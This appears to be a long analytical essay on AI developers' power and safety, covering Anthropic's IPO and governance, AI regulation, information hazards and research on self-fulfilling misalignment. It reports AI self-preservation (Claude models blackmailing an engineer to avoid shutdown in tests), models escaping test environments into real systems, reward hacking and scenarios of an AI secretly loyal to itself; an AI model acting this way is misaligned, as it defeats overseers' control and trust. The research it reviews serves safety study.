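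Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts on X. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and caring more about beating each other than about safety. Two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement. In another reaction, a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10 per cent, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

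Coxon could partly answer the charge of marketing. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, his former employer, but he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives too.

His testimony is more useful on motives than on conduct. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared it would, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead. If he is right, the race itself partly produces the belief that a rival would go ahead anyway.

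Amodei's argument also depends on how much delay "nearly as fast" implies. In an essay of 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, he urged the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research. On this view, a delay of a few weeks would be worth little. In January he had called substantially slowing the technology untenable, though he allowed for a "slight moderation". The later essay suggests he now thinks coordination is more possible, or more urgent.

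Amodei went further when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. He promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If Anthropic keeps this promise, it will sometimes have to stop while its rivals continue, and the second step of the case will no longer apply to it.

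Anthropic could probably afford to delay a new model for the next year or so, but a pause of several years would be much harder. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's commitments to future purchases and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Much of this cost is fixed, while revenue depends on how much customers use the models, so slow growth could leave the company short of money. But only $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, and the company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public. It could also keep selling existing models during a delay.

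The best defence of continuing to develop AGI is that a careful developer may be better than the one that would otherwise take its place. This defence depends on the careful developer replacing a careless one, not adding to the number of developers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless developer has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 5 per cent chance. If the careful developer replaces the careless one, the risk halves. If both build AGI and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe rises to 14.5 per cent.

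So far, new AI companies have mostly joined the existing ones rather than replaced them. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, partly over safety, and the two companies now compete at the frontier. A careful company can still reduce the total risk if its rivals copy its safeguards or if it persuades governments to require them of everyone. Amodei says Anthropic has pushed hard for chip controls and regulation, and that American policymakers have largely rejected both. Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that other companies may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

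### Eleven people and a board

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and the public can buy only one of them. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that two classes, F and T, consist of a single share each, and those two shares control the company.

The Class F share belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, and issuing new shares cannot dilute it. The founders decide by majority how to vote it, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can therefore outvote all the other shareholders. Without a majority, its votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

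The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to represent its mission rather than its investors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. They now elect four of seven. One of the trust's five seats is empty, and the trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

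Seven founders and four trustees can therefore choose the entire board of a company worth around $2 trillion on its first day of trading. The two groups limit each other, because the founders cannot appoint a majority of directors and the trustees have no vote on most other matters that go to shareholders. Directors could in principle remove a chief executive who wanted to release a dangerous model.

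OpenAI's experience gives some reason to doubt that they would succeed. In November 2023, its board, which answered to a charity and had no duty to make money for investors, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal power to do this, but most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back and replace most of the directors.

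Suppliers can also influence a developer without votes or a board seat if they control the machines on which it trains its models. Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. The strategic partners' special shares carry almost no voting rights, but Anthropic relies on both companies for computing and competes with both in AI.

Some other developers concentrate power even more. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) reports that Elon Musk owns about 42 per cent of SpaceX's cash-flow rights but controls more than 80 per cent of the votes. Anthropic's arrangement spreads power fairly widely by comparison, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* draws the same contrast.

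Founder control may also be safer than control by ordinary shareholders, who mostly want higher profits and might vote out managers who delayed a model for safety's sake. Anthropic warned investors that its structure could produce decisions that conflict with their financial interests, which is what someone worried about a race should want. But the arrangement depends on the character of the people in charge. If four founders came to care more about winning than about safety, the public shareholders could not stop them, and everyone would have to rely on the trust.

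Amodei himself thinks ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is unlikely to cope with powerful AI. He suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products as propaganda.

### How California and the European Union define the danger

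Governments have begun to regulate AI developers rather than rely only on their promises. The two most important laws are California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Both define the severe risks that developers of the most capable models must manage.

| | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the danger | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |
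| Models | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Presumed to pose the risk above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | Test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents |
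| Power to remove a model | None | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw it |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California sets its threshold far below a global catastrophe. The sarin attack on the Tokyo underground would probably have met it, because it seriously injured more than 50 people. A low threshold makes sense in a safety law because regulators want to hear about small disasters before a large one happens.

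The Californian definition covers only harm from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A company that used its models to manipulate voters over several years could do grave damage without creating a "catastrophic risk" under that definition. The European definition could cover that case because it includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, but it is much vaguer, and a company could argue for years about what counts as significant.

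Both laws leave gaps for government use of AI. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the US federal government, and the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government that misused AI to hold on to power might therefore fall outside both.

The penalties differ enormously. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $1 million every eight minutes. Three per cent of its revenue for the first nine months of the year would be about $1 billion. California's law works mainly through publicity, and a company that truthfully disclosed a reckless plan could comply with much of it.

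Fear of lawsuits and the cost of insurance restrain most dangerous industries, but they may do little to restrain AGI developers. Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Once the damage exceeded what the company could pay, a larger disaster would cost it nothing more. Because the company would bear only part of the loss, it would have less reason to prevent such a disaster.

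Companies also decide for themselves how to respond to many failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both paused some tests while they added monitoring. The companies deserve credit for announcing the failures, but they alone decided how long the pauses would last.

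### The government as regulator and customer

American law gives regulators few formal powers over AI models, but in 2026 the federal government showed that it could remove one from the market within days. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of a new model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which recounts these events, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

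This undermines the claim that outside checks are weak, at least in the United States, because a company with trillion-dollar ambitions lost its two best products for 19 days. A better criticism is that the check is unpredictable. Under an ordinary licensing law, a company would know which tests its model had to pass, and outsiders could judge whether officials had applied them fairly. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its testing framework.

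The government is also a customer, and in that role it has objected to a developer's caution. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its AI, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed the dispute among the risks in its prospectus.

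Courts have split over the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A month later, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

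The government's position has some merit, because voters can remove a president but not the founders of a private company, and an army that depends on a supplier's continuing approval is vulnerable. The company also has a strong case. Amodei had written in January that mass surveillance of a democracy's own citizens should be a "bright red line", and that existing law might not prevent it. If he is right, a supplier's refusal could be one of the few remaining obstacles to such surveillance.

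These disputes make it hard to count companies and states as separate actors. The state can halt a company's release, buy its products and demand that it drop its restrictions, while the company builds something the state cannot easily build for itself. Amodei also worries about a closer alliance between them. He observes that AI data centres account for a substantial part of American economic growth, which ties the government's political interests to the companies' financial ones. He thinks this already makes technology companies reluctant to criticise the government.

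### Amodei's ranking of who might seize power

Amodei's January essay ranks four kinds of actor by how much he fears they would use AI to seize or entrench power. He considers who has the most access to AI, who starts with the most political power and who has a history of repression. His order is:

1. **China's ruling Communist Party.** China is second only to the United States in AI, and its government is autocratic and already uses AI for surveillance, including in its repression of the Uyghurs. He thinks it has the clearest path to AI-enabled totalitarian rule.
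2. **Democracies with advanced AI.** He wants them to have AI for defence. But their laws and customs stop the army and intelligence services from turning on citizens partly because repression takes many willing people, and AI could do those people's work.
3. **Other undemocratic states with large data centres.** Most cannot build leading models, but they could seize the data centres on their territory and run models there.
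4. **AI companies.** They train the models, control large data centres, know most about using AI and reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. They lack a state's legitimacy and its infrastructure.

The last point is the main reason for putting companies at the bottom. A company has no army, police force or prisons, and building much of what it would need for a dictatorship would be illegal, or at least look very suspicious. The June order supports Amodei's argument, since Anthropic obeyed a government department and withdrew its models. He still thinks a company could use its products to "brainwash" users, and admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to write this.

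He has a commercial interest in this order, since his company competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the chip controls he proposes. Even so, China's place at the top is easy to defend on his criteria, because it combines advanced AI with a powerful and repressive state. The order of the last two is harder to defend. A state that can only run other people's models has much less access to AI than the company that trained them, and its hold on a seized data centre might last only until the hardware became obsolete.

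The ranking also covers only deliberate attempts to take power. Companies would rank much higher for accidents, because a leading developer has a chance to make a mistake in training a new model every few months, while a government that merely hosts a data centre does not.

### How fast the danger could arrive

This case assumes that AI will soon be powerful enough for its developers' decisions to matter to everybody. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give reasons to doubt that this will happen soon in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the prospect of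 AI automating AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence.

If they are right, other people would need years to fit a developer's new model into their own products and work, so governments would have time to notice harm and respond. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence, and it does not depend on controlling any one company.

Amodei agrees that adoption takes time but thinks the delay will be short. He also sees slow institutions as a risk rather than a safeguard. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares politics to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a whole day to say hello. Slow businesses would delay AI's effects on the economy, but slow governments would also delay protection against its dangers.

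The two sides may be thinking of different harms. Mass unemployment would require thousands of employers to reorganise their work, which would limit how fast it could happen. A cyberattack requires only one user with a capable model, and a developer that uses its own models to build better ones does not have to wait for customers. The argument that slow adoption limits harm therefore applies best to economic upheaval and least to misuse and accidents inside the companies. Even there, practical obstacles would slow some harms, as they did in Aum Shinrikyo's laboratories.

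### A developer compared with a nuclear state

| | Nuclear superpower | AGI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Thousands of usable warheads | Models that may help people attack others or take power; the worst harms remain forecasts |
| Intent | To threaten mass killing so as not to have to carry it out | To sell a useful product without causing the harm |
| Oversight | Legislatures, military law and treaties, with much kept secret | Boards, new disclosure laws and unpredictable government orders |
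| Decision-makers | A president or a few leaders, then a chain of people who must obey | A few executives and directors; at Anthropic, 11 people can choose the board |

The nuclear states have far greater means of causing a global catastrophe than AGI developers do. The Joint Chiefs could estimate how many people their 1961 war plan would kill, and the weapons to carry it out already existed. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for a developer, whose models might never be able to cause a global catastrophe or might cause one beyond what war planners could have imagined.

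AGI developers have better intentions than nuclear states, which build their weapons to be able to kill. A company's AI model can be a complete success without ever harming anybody, and it may also help to cure diseases. But good intentions provide little protection against error, as the Castle Bravo nuclear test showed.

Oversight of nuclear-armed governments and AI companies differs less than it might seem. Voters can replace the leaders of a democracy, and governments have negotiated treaties to limit nuclear weapons, although New START has lapsed. But nuclear planners worked for decades in greater secrecy than any AI company does. The public learned the expected death toll of the 1961 plan half a century later, whereas it could read Anthropic's warnings before buying the company's shares.

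Developers also make dangerous decisions much more often than leaders of nuclear states do. No leader has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, and any leader who considered one would know how grave the choice was. A model release is an ordinary business event, with a launch date and customers waiting. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee that it will judge correctly. Even if each release carries a tiny risk, the risks add up. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June, whereas nobody can recall a missile. But the company cannot withdraw a model that outsiders have already downloaded or stolen.

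In both cases very few people decide, but a nuclear order has to pass through many others. A US president can order an attack without anyone's consent, but officers must carry it out, and on B-59 nobody relayed the captain's order. Amodei's main fear about AI weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could direct an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. The same could become true inside the companies. Building a leading model has taken hundreds of skilled employees, who can object, leak or resign as Coxon did. As AI takes over more of their work, the people at the top will need fewer of them to agree.

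## How safety advocates can spread dangerous ideas

The safety community, meaning the researchers, campaigners and funders who work to prevent global catastrophes, mostly produces warnings. It has no warheads, oil wells or data centres, but its warnings can do harm if the wrong person learns something from them. The more accurate and specific a warning is, the more that person can learn from it.

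In *The map of agents which may create x-risks*, Turchin warns that new ideas about danger could inspire terrorists. This is plausible because researchers and attackers both want to know how a few people could do enormous damage. Researchers want to protect against it, but anyone can read what they publish.

Torres named the problem in the title of a 2018 paper, *Agential Risks and Information Hazards: An Unavoidable but Dangerous Topic?* A catalogue that matches motives to weapons, which Torres had recommended to police and intelligence agencies, could also help a reader who already has the motive. But an agency that avoided the subject for this reason might have to wait for somebody to act before it could respond.

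Much of the catalogue is probably harmless, because Kaczynski, Aum Shinrikyo and the Columbine killers were notorious long before philosophers classified them. Matching people to weapons is more sensitive. Torres has continued to publish on dangerous agents, including the 2023 typology of their goals, and so seems to think the benefits are worth the risk.

### Bostrom's information hazards

The standard vocabulary comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The paper then divides these hazards by the kind of information involved.

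- A **data hazard** comes from specific details. Bostrom's examples include the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. A more ordinary one would be the combination of a safe.
- An **idea hazard** comes from a general idea, without the details. The idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb could be all the guidance that a well-prepared team of physicists needed. After 1945, every government also knew that such a bomb would work.
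- An **attention hazard** comes from pointing at something that is already public. A newspaper could use public records to list the museums with the weakest alarms, and still save a thief months of research.

Safety researchers rarely publish blueprints, so they are most likely to create what Bostrom calls attention hazards, which arise from drawing attention to a dangerous idea. He explains that an attacker who wants to do a lot of harm must first find an effective method among countless possibilities. If experts talk mainly about defending against viruses, they signal that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives. The better the experts are at finding society's worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

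Keeping quiet can also backfire, because an enemy who notices the silence may guess that the secret is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir, which he calls rather dull. It became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Bostrom accepts that all this applies to his own field and that efforts to think about existential risk might do more harm than good, though he likes to believe they help on balance. He offers no evidence for that belief because his aim was to list the ways information can cause harm, not to measure how common or serious they are.

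His definition leaves out false information, whose dangers he thought were often obvious. It therefore excludes exaggerated warnings and fiction, although both can influence what an attacker tries or how an AI model behaves.

### The al-Qaeda memo

The best-known evidence that a warning reached an attacker comes from a computer in Kabul. The *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison bought two computers there after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The seller said they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, whom an American airstrike had killed that November.

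The files included a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, sent to Atif on 15 April 1999. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological weapons, and he wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were easy to make.

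Al-Zawahiri and Atif started a chemical and biological weapons programme the next month. They called it "Yogurt" and gave it a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The 9/11 attacks, by comparison, cost al-Qaeda $400,000 to $500,000, according to the 9/11 Commission.

The programme achieved very little. Its first scientist, the Pakistani microbiologist Abdur Rauf Ahmed, failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor was Yazid Sufaat, a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps who had a bachelor's degree. Sufaat worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. He then tried to start again in Indonesia, but the scientist he approached refused to help, and Malaysian police arrested him in December 2001.

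A US commission concluded in 2005 that al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme had been more advanced than intelligence agencies first thought, but the group never carried out an anthrax attack.

Pita and Gunaratna suggest that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997, Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of him with the bag was allegedly found in Afghanistan. If this was the warning al-Zawahiri had in mind, it came from a senior government official who wanted public attention rather than from the safety community.

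The message is unusually good evidence because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent the remark. But al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction does not seem to have come from Western warnings. The structure it adopted in the early 1990s included a committee for such weapons, and Osama bin Laden had already declared in 1998 that acquiring them was a religious duty. Harmouch (2026) also describes the ambition as longstanding.

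Others explain al-Qaeda's choice of biological weapons differently. George Tenet, a former CIA director, thought that the group became interested in weapons of mass destruction after Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in 1995. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* suggests that frustration with a stalled nuclear programme may have led al-Qaeda to try biological weapons. Bin Laden also spoke of wanting a deterrent.

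These accounts are compatible with the message if the warnings affected which weapon al-Qaeda tried but not whether it wanted one, which is how an attention hazard should work. The evidence is suggestive. An attacker wrote that warnings had directed his attention, but nobody can know what he would have tried without them, and a single case cannot show how often this happens.

The warnings may also have misled al-Zawahiri. He believed that biological weapons were simple to make, but his programme could not get past the early steps. An exaggerated warning can waste an attacker's time, but it could also tempt a more capable group to pursue such weapons.

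In the autumn of 2001, someone posted anthrax to politicians and journalists in the United States, killing five people. The letters contained phrases such as "Death to America", which made them seem to come from jihadists, but al-Qaeda was not involved. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), the FBI eventually held Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher working for the US government, solely responsible. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before any trial, and some scientists still doubt the case against him. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had expert knowledge and access to secure laboratories, and did not need a public warning to direct him to anthrax.

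### Telling governments that AGI is decisive

Governments and companies that hear a warning about a technology can also conclude that it is worth having. Anyone who says that AGI could end the world implies that it would be extraordinarily powerful, and a reader worried about rivals may pay more attention to the power than to the danger.

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, which told President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. Roosevelt set up a committee that autumn. The fear was reasonable, but the letter helped start the programme that built the first atomic bombs, and Germany never came close to building one. The American project moved slowly until British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practical, so the letter was only one cause.

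Bostrom explains how hurrying can hurt even the country in the lead. Suppose that spies and leaks prevent the leader from staying more than about one generation of weapons ahead. If the leader then works faster, its lead does not grow, and both sides sooner get weapons that make war more destructive. Bostrom argues that a country with utterly superior conventional forces might therefore harm itself by rushing to invent a fission bomb long before its enemies could. The leader would do better to advance as slowly as it safely could. A mistaken warning that a rival is about to catch up would push it to hurry instead.

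People most often accuse the essay *Situational Awareness* of this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in June 2024. He warned that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and bring a decisive military advantage, and that the United States had to build it before China did. Five months later, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the country race to AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. In the forum thread *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a contributor lists the essay's effect on "race dynamics" as a possible example and credits the suggestion to the AI researcher Jan Kulveit.

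The timing fits, but the commission might have made the same recommendation without Aschenbrenner, because its job is to look for threats from China. The rivalry was also much older than his essay, and governments could see for themselves that AI was becoming powerful. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, a year after a Google DeepMind program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

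The same thread also links to a February 2023 post in which OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Yudkowsky was one of the first people to warn that AI could kill everyone. Altman knew what had interested people in the field, but he may have been teasing a critic. His remark also concerns researchers and investors more than governments.

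AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) links the belief that superintelligence is an urgent danger to how funders allocate resources. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as intended. Governments, companies and charities backed the Alignment Project, a British fund. In both cases, the money went to safety research rather than to an AI race.

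Governments have also responded to warnings with caution. The same warning that makes one official want to own a technology can make another want to regulate it. In November 2023, six months after the chief executives of the leading developers signed the statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety and announced an institute to test advanced models.

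The arguments above rely on timing and one executive's opinion. They make a suggestive case that warnings increased interest in AGI, but include no causal evidence that warnings made governments race. Better evidence would be a memo or interview in which an official said that a safety argument had persuaded the government to race. It would also have to separate the safety community's influence from that of developers, who have products to sell and whose leaders call AGI both dangerous and immensely valuable in the same essays.

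### Stories about hostile AI in training data

Warnings about AI can also end up in the text used to train AI. In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. Developers then train it further, in post-training, to be a helpful assistant. If the pretraining text often depicts AI systems as treacherous, a model that has learned to predict such text may behave the same way when told that it is an AI.

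Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this self-fulfilling misalignment in March 2025. Misalignment means behaviour that goes against what an AI's developers or users intend. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, he proposed experiments and urged the leading companies to act quickly if the results confirmed the effect. Text does not have to be true to have this effect, so novels and films could matter as much as technical reports.

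An early experiment, reported by Anthropic researchers in January 2025, had already given the idea some support. They trained models on invented documents about reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score without properly doing its task. Models trained on documents that described reward hacking as common did it more, even though the documents contained no demonstrations of it.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario about a possible AI takeover, uses the same experiment to defend its own writing. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies to readers who say it should not write about misaligned AI in case doing so helps cause it. It points out that some reward hacking remained after training that taught the models only how to format their answers, but that reward hacking fell steeply after every kind of post-training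 that addressed behaviour. The group accepts that writing about misalignment can contribute to it, but argues that this usually takes very prominent text and little or no corrective training afterwards. The group has an obvious interest in this conclusion, though anyone can check the experiment it cites.

### The pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues

One reader of Turner's post suggested training a small model on writing about AI doom to see whether it behaved worse. Someone replied asking for a more realistic test, with such text scattered through the pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind.

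They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. This is far smaller than a leading commercial model. Each model was trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The models differed in what this text contained about AI:

- The baseline model had ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining text and replaced it with other material.
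- A third model had ordinary text plus invented documents in which AI systems faced an important choice and behaved badly. These made up about 1 per cent of the total.
- A fourth had ordinary text plus about the same amount of invented material in which AI systems behaved well.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered a good action and a bad one. In one, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. For 2,671 of the questions, they had generated invented documents about similar situations, with an average of about 2,800 bad and 2,800 good documents per question. They generated none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would spread to those questions too. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

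| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

This is causal evidence, because the researchers chose the text and kept the rest of the training as similar as they could. It shows that what people write about AI can change how a small model answers questions about its own behaviour.

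But the documents about bad AI, which most resemble the safety writing that people worry about, had the weakest effect. They raised the rate by 6 points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, so 51 per cent does not show a general preference for the bad action. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, because each took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip. Chance variation between training runs could partly explain a difference of 6 points, but a difference of 36 points is much harder to explain that way.

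Removing discussion of AI cut the rate more, by 14 points on the matching questions and 18 on the others. This comes closer to testing what would happen if everyone stopped writing about dangerous AI, but the filter also removed neutral and cheerful writing about AI, so the result does not show how much of the drop came from removing warnings. Tice and colleagues add that the filtered model had seen hardly any examples of AI in high-stakes situations and had probably not learned the reasons for behaving badly in them. It may have chosen the better-sounding answer without detecting any reason to choose the other.

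All four models then went through identical post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline model chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time and the model with good examples 9 per cent. So some effects of pretraining lasted, which counts against the AI Futures Project's view. But the model that had seen extra bad examples now did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. In other versions of the experiment that added the bad examples only late in training, some of the harm remained after post-training.

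The test measured which of two written answers a model preferred, not what it would do with real tools over a long task. The post-training was also simpler than leading companies use, and its safety examples mostly covered harmful requests from users rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI. Tice and colleagues do not know whether the effect would grow or shrink in much larger models.

### Blackmail by Claude

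Anthropic has since blamed fiction for its own models' use of blackmail in tests. In 2025, it reported that AI models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios, for example threatening an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had done this in *Teaching Claude Why*.

Kutasov and colleagues considered whether post-training had accidentally encouraged the model's behaviour in the blackmail test or had failed to cover such situations. They concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. Most of that training had consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the test the model was acting on its own with software tools. They think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations of how an AI behaves that it had learned in pretraining,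 most likely from science fiction.

The model behaved worse when the AI in a similar scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. The researchers also trained a model on stories about admirable AI systems and on documents about the constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

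Anthropic was more definite in public. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a post on X in which the company said it believed the original source of the behaviour was internet text that portrays AI as evil. The experiments do not prove this, because good stories could correct a behaviour that had some other cause. To test the claim properly, Anthropic would have to train the same model without the bad stories. The explanation also suits the company because it puts the origin of the problem outside its own work, although Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge the gaps in its training.

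Even if the explanation is right, it implicates science fiction more than the safety community. None of these experiments separates researchers' warnings from novels, films and news reports. One commenter on Turner's post doubted that self-censorship by safety writers would make any difference in a training set of trillions of tokens. Another thought these writers should at least try to stop AI companies from collecting their work. Turner himself called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

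There is therefore causal evidence for this mechanism in small models answering written questions, and suggestive evidence that it contributed to Claude's blackmail. There is no evidence that safety advocates' own writing has made a commercial model behave worse.

Developers can also do more about this problem than writers can, because they choose the training data. Two studies tested remedies that didn't require anyone to stop publishing warnings. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI, even when they added the examples only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining. Adding examples lowered average scores on general ability tests by between 2 and 4 percentage points. Kutasov and colleagues eliminated the blackmail and similar behaviour in their tests by using a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas.

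## How actions taken for safety can add to the danger

People who fear a catastrophe can do more harm through their actions than through their words. Turchin warned about using a smaller catastrophe to prevent a larger one, and several people have proposed this, mostly before a safety community existed. Others have built what they feared, or created a new hazard while preparing a defence.

### Szilard, Einstein and the German bomb

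Leo Szilard tried to keep the physics secret before he asked anyone to build a bomb. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, he asked physicists in several countries not to publish their follow-up work. A Paris team led by Frédéric Joliot-Curie published anyway in the spring of 1939, and within days German scientists wrote to their government about nuclear explosives.

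Szilard then tried to make sure Germany would not be first. In a letter signed on 2 August 1939, Einstein told President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Roosevelt's new committee provided only $6,000 for experiments, so the letter's immediate effect was modest.

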